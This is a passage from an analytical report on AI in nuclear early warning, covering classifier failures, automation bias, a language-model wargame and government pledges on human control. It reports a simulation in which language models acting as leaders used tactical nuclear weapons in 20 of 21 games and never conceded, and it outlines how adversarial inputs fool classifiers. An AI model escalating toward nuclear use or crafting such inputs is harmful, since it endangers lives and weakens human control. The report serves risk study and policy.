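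Experience may not protect an operator much from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also one in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how a head of state would act, because he wouldn't see the raw data and would hear of an attack from officers who had already accepted the warning. He would rarely have practised, and he would face consequences that no survey can reproduce. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which might make him less ready to launch. But he would also be very unsure of his own judgement, and in Holbrook's experiment the least confident participants deferred to the machine most.

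How often the person accepts false alarms matters for choosing a default. The earlier comparison assumed that he misjudged 5% of alarms, which gave 0.0045 false launches a year under default-to-hold and 0.0145 under default-to-launch. If he accepted 58% of false alarms, the figures would be about 0.052 and 0.062, or one false launch every 19 years against one every 16. Requiring his approval would then offer little protection, because he would usually give it.

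That comparison also made the doubtful assumption that he made the same mistakes whether he had to approve a launch or veto one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Under default-to-launch, he lets a false alarm through by doing nothing, so he may be slower to stop a launch than to refuse one.

None of the experiments described here compared approval with a veto. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission, because their respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice. A direct test would give two groups the same alarms and the same time limit. One group would have to approve each response before it went ahead, and the other would have to stop any response it didn't want. If one group let through 10% of false alarms and the other 20%, a test with about 200 people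 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each participant would first need to see a long run of correct reports, since people who expect a mistake are more likely to catch it.

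## Tests of machine learning classifiers and the errors they make

The way a warning machine tells a missile from everything else affects how often people have to correct it and how hard its mistakes are to spot. Older warning software follows rules that engineers wrote. A learned classifier is trained on examples to sort readings into classes, such as "missile" and "no missile". Learned classifiers often make fewer ordinary mistakes than written rules, but they can fail badly on cases unlike their training examples, with no sign that anything is wrong.

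### Written rules and learned ones

A rule-based system might report a missile if an object is above a certain height, faster than a certain speed and on a path that ends in the defended country. Engineers choose these limits, and anyone with the program can read them. After the moon set off the alarm at Thule in 1960, engineers could work out how its echoes had got through and block them.

To build a learned classifier, engineers collect thousands of readings and label each with its correct class. The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers, often millions of them, and gets most answers wrong. After each batch of examples, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the program's errors on that batch. The finished classifier gives each new reading a score for each class, and its operators choose the score at which it raises an alarm.

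Nobody can read those millions of numbers as a set of rules. Avin and Amadae (2019) point out in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers can scrutinise the training procedure, but often can't scrutinise the resulting behaviour as closely as they could a written rule. If a learned classifier mistakes the moon for a missile, engineers can retrain it with added examples of the moon, but they then have to check whether it has become worse at something else.

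Rules also break down in unfamiliar conditions. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that conventional radar detectors depend on a statistical model of clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from sources such as waves or the ground. They perform poorly when the clutter doesn't fit the model, and learned detectors have outperformed them in complex scenes. But engineers know what a conventional detector assumes because they wrote it down, while a learned detector may depend on a clue that nobody has noticed.

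### What learning could improve

The obvious benefit of machine learning classifiers is fewer routine false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles.

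Combining sensors could help even more. Suppose the readings of two sensors each average 4 standard deviations higher during an attack than in quiet periods, as in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, adding the readings gives a separation of about 5.7 standard deviations, which cuts the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks from 2.3% to about 0.2%. Engineers who know how the readings are distributed can do this with simple addition. Machine learning helps when they don't know, or when the evidence is a mixture of video, radar tracks and written reports.

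Earlier detection would give people more time to reject a false alarm. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, as in the model by Barrett and colleagues, about 42% are still unresolved after 3 minutes but only 24% after 5. Software can't provide all of that extra time, because a radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon. A government could also respond to earlier detection by launching sooner.

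Agahi also mentions using machine learning to watch the equipment itself for unusual patterns that suggest a fault. This could catch faults that nobody has written a rule to detect. For example, a program trained on NORAD's normal message traffic might have detected the effects of the faulty chip in June 1980. But a nuclear attack would also look unlike normal traffic, so the program could report a real attack as a malfunction.

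### New scenes and missing vehicles

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a classifier was trained on and the cases it is used on. Some of the clearest recent measurements of this shift come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines many pulses into an image of the ground.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those scenes and 22.8% in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes, compared with 2.5% expected from random guessing.

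To find out why, Shaya trained other copies of the network on images with the vehicle blanked out. These copies still identified the missing vehicle from the background 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. A network given the vehicle without the background did better in the new scenes than one given the whole picture, but it was still right just 30.8% of the time, so the background explains only part of the failure.

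An older test set of ten military vehicles has the same weakness, which the score on full images does not reveal. The network scored 99.1% on the full images and 73.3% when given only a thin frame of ground from the edge of each one.

Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle. When that angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training images, average accuracy was 57%. At 45 degrees away, it was 26%. Adding more angles didn't help when the total number of training images stayed fixed.

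Shaya's most worrying result for a warning system is that filling only some of the gaps in the training examples made the network worse at recognising the vehicle types still missing. At the largest gap between the training and test angles, the network recognised 22.4% of vehicles when it had seen none of the 40 types from the test angle. When it had seen 30 types from that angle, its accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. It labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from guessing. It got 68.6% right on the 30 types, so a user who tested it only on those would have thought it fairly competent.

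Russia's radar crews faced a gap of this kind with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. A classifier trained on every known missile, but on few research rockets, might label such a rocket as the missile it most resembled. As a simple protection, Shaya suggests measuring how far a new image's viewing angle is from the nearest training example and passing the image to an analyst if the difference is large. That works because the radar's operators always know the angle, but they wouldn't always know that a rocket was of a new type.

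These percentages shouldn't be applied to missile warning, because telling 40 similar vehicles apart is harder than telling a rising missile from a bird, and nobody has published a comparable test on a nuclear warning system. Shaya also tested only a few networks. However, the official results Shaya quotes for the same change of scene range from 12.9% to 33.6% for networks using this type of image, so the fall isn't limited to one network.

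### Misplaced confidence

A classifier that fails on unfamiliar cases would be less dangerous if its confidence were lower on those cases. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the standard measure, expected calibration error:

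calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 95% confidence, but only 90% of those are right. It gives the other 40% with 70% confidence, and 70% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

Classifiers that are well calibrated in training often become poorly calibrated when conditions change. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the calibration error of a network that reads digits rose from roughly 1.5% to 16% when the digits came from a different collection. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that some models combining optical and radar satellite images became overconfident where clouds hid the ground. The paper's own design stayed close to calibrated under cloud, so losing a sensor doesn't always make a model overconfident.

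Zang and colleagues studied the problem using measured radar echoes from the sea. They trained two detectors for each of four levels of sea roughness, then tested each one on 70 other datasets. For the simple task of deciding whether a target was present, the error rate implied by the detectors' average confidence was off by an average of about 32 percentage points. That figure gives equal weight to mild and severe failures, so it isn't the typical gap. The confidence scores were most misleading when the detector was performing worst, which is when an operator would most need a warning.

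Zang and colleagues also propose a remedy that compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training data. It cut the average misjudgement to about 2 points. But a real attack would suddenly change those proportions, and the method might then flag a detector as broken when it was correctly reporting hundreds of missiles. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged.

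Missile warning classifiers have a calibration problem even when conditions don't change, because attacks are so rare. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If half the training cases are simulated attacks, a confidence of 99.9% means the reading is 999 times as likely in an attack as at a quiet moment. If only one real reading in a million comes from an attack, a reading with that score has about a 0.1% chance of coming from one. Engineers can correct the score for this, but only if they know how often attacks happen.

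### Altered inputs

Unfamiliar cases can arise by accident, but an enemy can also create them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which changes to the input would raise the wrong answer's score fastest. The attacker makes a small change in that direction, checks the new score and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

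Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that researchers had studied classifiers' vulnerability to manipulated inputs heavily for several years without finding a robust solution. Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) still lists this vulnerability among the technical barriers to trusting artificial intelligence with nuclear decisions.

An attacker could use altered inputs to cause either failure in the always-never dilemma, by disguising a real attack as clutter so that the victim doesn't respond, or by making something harmless look like an attack. A country that expected to be the target of the retaliation would have little reason to fake an attack, but a third country or a terrorist group might want two other countries to fight.

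Doing this to a missile warning system would be much harder than doing it to a picture on a computer. The attacker would have to change what the sensor sees, for example with decoys or jamming, or break into the data after the sensor has recorded it. He would probably not have a copy of the classifier or many chances to test his changes. Avin and Amadae think an attacker is more likely to get in through less protected equipment around the nuclear system, such as satellites that relay images or the simulators on which planners test their strategies. No public test shows how well a missile warning classifier would resist these attacks, so the size of the risk is unknown.

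An attacker can also fool a written rule by launching slightly fewer missiles than its known minimum. But the rule's designers would know about this gap, whereas the builders of a learned classifier may not know which changes to the input would fool it.

### Models that fail together

A second classifier is a poor check on the first if both are prone to common-cause errors. Zang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same training data and design may give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

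They cite other work for this and don't measure it themselves, but Shaya's results give some idea of how much two models can overlap. Shaya's main network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Despite this difference, SARATR-X relied on the background even more heavily than the main network in familiar conditions, and its accuracy in the new scenes was only 16.8%.

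The main network was therefore wrong on 77.2% of the new images and SARATR-X on 83.2%. These add up to 160.4%, so the two must have been wrong on the same images at least 60% of the time. An operator could not have relied on either network to correct the other, though if they gave different wrong answers, the disagreement would have shown that something was wrong.

Buying classifiers from separate companies won't guarantee that their errors are independent if the companies start from the same pretrained network or use the same simulated attacks. A learned classifier and a set of written rules are probably less likely to share a fault, especially if each takes data directly from its own sensors.

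Software that combines sensors can also create a common-cause error, much as NORAD's message equipment did in June 1980. Shanahan worries about longer chains, in which one flawed model's output feeds several others, so that a small error has disproportionate effects by the time it reaches a leader.

### Training for an attack that has never happened

No country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can train or test a classifier on real attack data. Recordings do exist of test launches, space launches, clutter and false alarms. Engineers can use years of sensor readings to measure how often a classifier raises a false alarm in peacetime, but they have to simulate attacks to measure how often it would miss one.

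Simulated radar data differ from real data in ways that affect classifiers. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this gap among the main causes of distribution shift in radar images. Researchers can examine the gap directly for ordinary vehicles. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a collection that pairs measured images of ten vehicle types with carefully simulated copies. Nobody can make such pairs for a nuclear attack, because only the simulated data exist. Even real images of vehicles are scarce, which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the 40 vehicle types, attributes to the cost of collecting and labelling them.

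Parts of an attack are easier to simulate than the whole. Test launches show what a rising missile looks like, and physics predicts its path well. It is much harder to guess how an enemy would time the launches, which decoys and jamming it would use, whether it would attack the sensors first, or how the first nuclear explosions would affect the radars. Designers build simulators around what they expect an enemy to do, but a competent enemy has good reason to do something else.

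If a classifier made no errors in a million simulated cases, the rule of three would limit its error rate to about 3 in a million, but only for cases like the simulated ones. Suppose one real false alarm in 10,000 is unlike anything in the simulator, and the classifier mistakes half of those for an attack. Its true error rate is then at least 50 in a million. If it still mistook half of the unfamiliar false alarms for attacks, it could meet the earlier target of 2 in a million only if fewer than 4 false alarms in a million were unfamiliar. Simulated cases cannot show whether unfamiliar false alarms are that rare, because the simulator contains none of them.

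### Fewer alarms and a worse tail

A system with a lower average error rate can therefore have a higher chance of causing disaster. The table compares two imaginary systems that each face 100 routine false alarms and one unfamiliar false alarm a year. It assumes that officers wrongly believe one in 10,000 of the routine alarms that reach them from either system. It also assumes that they believe 1% of the unfamiliar ones from the rule-based system and 10% from the learned system, which they trust more because it raises so few alarms.

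| | Written rules | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Routine false alarms passed to officers | 10 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Unfamiliar false alarms passed to officers | 0.2 a year | 0.8 a year |
| All false alarms passed to officers | 10.2 a year | 0.9 a year |
| False alarms that officers believe | One in about 330 years | One in 12.5 years |

The learned classifier sends officers about an eleventh as many false alarms, but they believe a false alarm about 27 times as often. A test made up mostly of routine cases would show only the drop in false alarms.

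The learned system's errors would also be harder to recognise, because it would have filtered out most of the plainly absurd alarms, like those of June 1980.

This result depends on the invented figures, and a better classifier could reverse it. If officers still believed 10% of unfamiliar alarms, the learned system would perform better as long as it passed fewer than about 3% of them. Nobody knows whether a real system would pass so few, and the radar tests suggest that its accuracy on familiar cases would be a poor predictor.

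Governments could get some of the benefit at less risk by using a learned classifier to add information but not to hide any. Officers would still see the alarms that the classifier would have rejected, marked as probably false. They would have more work, but they would stay in practice and could disagree with the classifier. This wouldn't help with an automatic trigger, because no officers are involved.

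### Language models as crisis leaders

Language models have attracted more public attention than warning classifiers, largely because of one experiment. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, across seven kinds of crisis.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received verbal descriptions of them without numbers showing how extreme each one was.

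At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception appears to be the 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The sixth-turn entry for that game in the paper's table of nuclear escalation was therefore probably a signal rather than an explosion. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time.

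Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But only particular crises had deadlines, so other features of those crises may also have contributed.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the simulation changed its action to all-out war, because Payne had included a small chance that any action would accidentally become a more escalatory one. Only the side whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

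The experiment tested whether models chose to escalate, not how accurately they judged warnings. The models read no radar data, and the simulation showed each side what the other had actually done, so there were no false alarms to detect. The accidents were the closest thing to false alarms, but an opponent had to guess whether a real escalation was deliberate, not whether it had happened. The 95% figure is therefore not an error rate for a warning system, and a model that escalates readily might still be good at spotting a faulty sensor.

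Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Singer also thinks political leaders are very unlikely to allow this, because they wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. The results matter more when models are used for advice. Shanahan warns that officials may use a language model for an ordinary assessment that then feeds into nuclear planning without anyone mentioning the model. If the model tends to rule out concessions, a leader could receive fewer options without knowing why.

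### Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning today

There is much public evidence of interest in using artificial intelligence to track missiles, but very little about its use in nuclear warning. According to Agahi, existing American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put artificial intelligence directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in related systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, almost certain.

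The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including work to protect command systems from cyberattack.

The most detailed public document is a request to companies from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with proposals due in September 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should include confidence scores and support either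 human analysts or "automated workflows".

Agahi cites this request in discussing nuclear early warning, but Military Times' account doesn't mention nuclear warning. The request describes software the Pentagon would like to buy, and doesn't show that anyone has built it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software should give high-confidence notifications even when the data are degraded, and that companies would demonstrate it in an unclassified test environment. The radar and satellite studies found confidence scores least reliable when the data were bad, so a demonstration would need to check the scores under those conditions, as well as the speed.

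Less is known about other countries. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals involving artificial intelligence, none of which was for nuclear decisions. This is fair evidence of what the military publicly asks companies for, but it doesn't rule out secret projects. A classifier that helps a radar identify missiles also might not count as being for nuclear decisions.

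## Government commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India. Most of these pledges rule out letting a machine make the final decision. They are much less clear about whether a machine may report an attack, recommend a response or carry out a plan that a leader approved in advance.

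### The American, British and French promises

The American promise grew out of a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended restrictions on using AI in decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then suggested at the White House that the government rule out this use of AI. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the proposal weird because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about.

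The review promises to keep "a human in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warning and its assessment, which come before the president's decision.

In July 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France made a similar promise in a joint paper for the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The paper commits them to human control of, and involvement in, the actions critical to informing and carrying out their decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither document is legally binding, and a new president can replace a posture review without asking Congress.

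### Section 1638

Congress added its own provision in Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the section makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three concerns: how the weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

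Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA is part of a law but has weak legal force. Its heading, as listed in the AGORA database of AI laws under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a nonbinding opinion. The section also contains a statement of policy with firmer wording, but "should not" is weaker than a prohibition. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, therefore overstates its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* when it claims that final authorization remains firmly under human control. Encode also says that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

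### China, India and Russia

After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' accounts affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the White House official responsible for arms control, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get this statement. He counts it as a win, but he wouldn't call two matching accounts an agreement. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described the statement to War on the Rocks as a valuable first step.

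India took a similar position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026. Its representative, Manish Tewari, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari stated this as a principle during a debate and did not explain how India would apply it to its own forces.

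Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it does not specify what a machine may do before or after that decision. Russia has also resisted United Nations texts on military AI. It voted against a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and its representative argued that the text undermined expert talks already under way in another forum, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

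CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia won a committee vote, by 79 to 57, for its own AI resolution, which covers development and access to technology and expressly excludes military use. None of this proves that Russia wants machines to launch its weapons, but Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined none of the pledges described here.

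### Votes and talks since 2025

In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that Mexico led the effort because it was concerned about programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour.

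Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it. The Russian site, which isn't a strong source, attributes the lack of support to vague language that could restrict military development.

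Three governments that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a demand for it at the United Nations in 2025, possibly because the demand was broader. The 2022 promises apply to actions critical to a decision, while the United Nations text applies to whole command systems, which could include software that merely routes messages or looks for intruders. A government could therefore make the promise and reject the text without contradicting itself.

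The American vote may also reflect a wider change of policy. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a committee draft about military AI in general, and the United States did not abstain, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against the Assembly's next text on the subject. In February 2026 it opposed a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and its representative said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). Britain and France did not vote against the general text on military AI, so their objection in 2025 was probably to the nuclear resolution itself.

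Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* notes that General Assembly resolutions are generally not legally binding but can help establish norms. A norm does little to restrain nuclear-armed states when none of them has voted for it.

The 2026 NPT review conference gave governments another chance to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated that humanity must never give up that control, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames several countries, whereas Russia alone had blocked agreement in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies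 and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. An agreement would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the treaty.

Talks between the United States and China have gone a little further. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for discussing incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and do not limit either side's technology. An incident channel could still help on the never side of the dilemma, because a government that saw a puzzling launch or intrusion could ask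 about it.

Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in discussions around a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. An agreement would be Russia's first pledge of this kind alongside the other two countries, but the report did not include an agreed text.

### Which steps the pledges cover

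The table applies the wording of each pledge to five situations. The entries are interpretations, since no government has published detailed rules for applying its pledge.

| Pledge | Automated warning | Machine recommendations | Final decision | Plan approved in advance | No leader reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American review and joint paper, 2022 | A person must take part | A person must take part | Covered | Unclear | Not addressed |
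| Section 1638, 2024 | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Covers how people carry it out | Probably needs a further human act | Not addressed |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024, and India's speech, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Not addressed |
| United Nations resolution, 2025 | Covered if warning counts as part of command | Probably covered | Covered | Probably needs continuing oversight | Not addressed |

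The omission of warning systems from these commitments is partly deliberate. McGuire says that people sometimes misstate the American promise as "no AI" anywhere in nuclear command, which he calls profoundly wrong, because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in detecting attacks. If AI did reduce false alarms, a pledge that kept it out of warning systems would make false launches more likely.

A leader can control the decision and still depend on a machine for everything he knows about the attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be in that case, or when events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. In experiments, people often accepted a machine's wrong advice, which supports this concern.

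The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing vast data streams. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Although the remark doesn't establish that AI judges missile warnings, it suggests that the "informing" part of the 2022 promise already matters, because somebody has to decide which of those analyses are critical to a president's decision.

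Agahi gives a conventional example from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents this as a danger of relying on assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the strike, but requiring a human to make the final decision does not correct a wrong target file.

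Plans approved in advance are a larger loophole. Suppose that during a crisis, a president orders a machine to launch missiles if sensors confirm nuclear explosions on American soil and nobody in the line of succession answers for an hour. The president could claim that a human controlled the decision because he made it himself, and the Biden-Xi sentence sets no limit on how far in advance a person may decide. Section 1638 has weak legal force but is stricter on this point. It calls for human actions in carrying out the decision, so somebody would probably have to act after the conditions were met, though switching on the machine could arguably be enough.

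The American promise also leaves a gap, because it covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use but not the decisions in between. McGuire is sure that people will delegate decisions once nuclear weapons have been launched, and thinks AI might then make some of the decisions to use more. Vaddi imagines a president approving one general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack their targets without further approval. He says no American nuclear weapon works like this now, and he is looking 30 years ahead. A clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons would close much of this gap, and McGuire would be comfortable with one for the foreseeable future.

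The pledges give even less guidance for when no leader can be reached. Pre-delegation to a general would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording because a human would still make the decision, and so would the Soviet Perimeter system if its duty crew really decides. The American texts refer to decisions by the president, so it is unclear what standard applies if a commander decides instead. A pledge could name the people who may decide and state that the weapons will not be launched if none of them can be reached, but an enemy would then know whom to kill to prevent retaliation.

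### Making human control checkable

Several groups want governments to turn their general promise of human control into working rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must set such rules for human launch authority to be meaningful. Kimball warns that the speed of AI could weaken oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it, which suggests that the rules should cover planning long before a crisis.

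The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, proposes fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These independent, comprehensive reviews are repeated at intervals and assess how well a government has protected its nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She adds that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

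A review of this kind could test whether a person has real control. Reviewers could trace every input to a warning display and check whether two apparently separate reports had passed through the same model. They could also run false alarms on separate training equipment and time how long officers took to reject them. If officers had still not resolved many of the alarms by the time a leader would have to decide, the government could allow more time, add an independent source of warning, or stop claiming that the officer is a safeguard.

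The European Leadership Network has proposed that states stop using high-risk AI models in nuclear command until they agree on how to assess the risks. For less risky models, it proposed official talks about keeping human control, while outside experts worked on practical ways to ensure oversight. The hard part would be agreeing on which models are high-risk, since even an apparently harmless program that summarises intelligence could mislead a leader.

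Other proposals rely on hardware. Pravda.Ru describes plans to physically separate launch systems from networks that run AI, to send intelligence to command centres only through one-way links with human operators, and to require two mechanical keys. These measures could stop a program from issuing a launch order by itself, but a false alarm could still reach command centres through the one-way links and might persuade two officers to turn their keys.

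### Whether unverifiable pledges are worth making

A strong objection to these pledges is that nobody can verify them. Satellites can photograph silos but not the software that controls launches. Inspections would reveal secrets that an enemy could exploit, and engineers could change a program after the inspectors had left. If a country hid an automatic link in one of its 100 command systems, inspectors who examined ten at random would have a 10% chance of picking the right one, and they might still miss the link.

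A fail-safe review avoids part of this problem because its findings are mainly for the government that orders it. That government can give reviewers access it would never give a foreign inspector, and it benefits from finding a fault even if it publishes nothing. Other countries would still have to take its word for the result, and reviewers in a closed political system might not be independent enough to report bad news. War on the Rocks suggests judging the US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. By that standard, exchanging accounts of past false alarms or explaining how officers check a warning could be useful, even though neither would prove that a country was keeping its pledge.

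A second objection is that human control weakens the always side of the dilemma, because an attack that killed everyone with authority to retaliate would prevent retaliation. The size of this effect depends on how many people can decide. In the earlier comparison of defaults, a system with a deputy failed to retaliate in 8.8% of attacks, against 3% for a machine that launched by default. The only additional attackers the machine would deter are those who valued success at roughly 10 to 32 times the harm that retaliation would do them. Keeping the pledge would reduce the ability to retaliate much more for a state that would probably lose all its deputies and communications at once. Russia's fear of losing its leadership in an attack may be one reason it has not made the pledge, although its government has not said so.

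The two objections partly offset each other. An adversary that can't verify the pledge can't rule out automatic retaliation, so a state that honestly gives up automation keeps a little of automation's deterrent effect. A state that makes the pledge but secretly keeps an automatic trigger runs the full risk of a false launch, and its promise makes the trigger less likely to deter anyone. It might still keep the trigger to be sure of retaliating if deterrence failed, or to reveal it in a crisis, when the other side would have little time to work out whether it was real.
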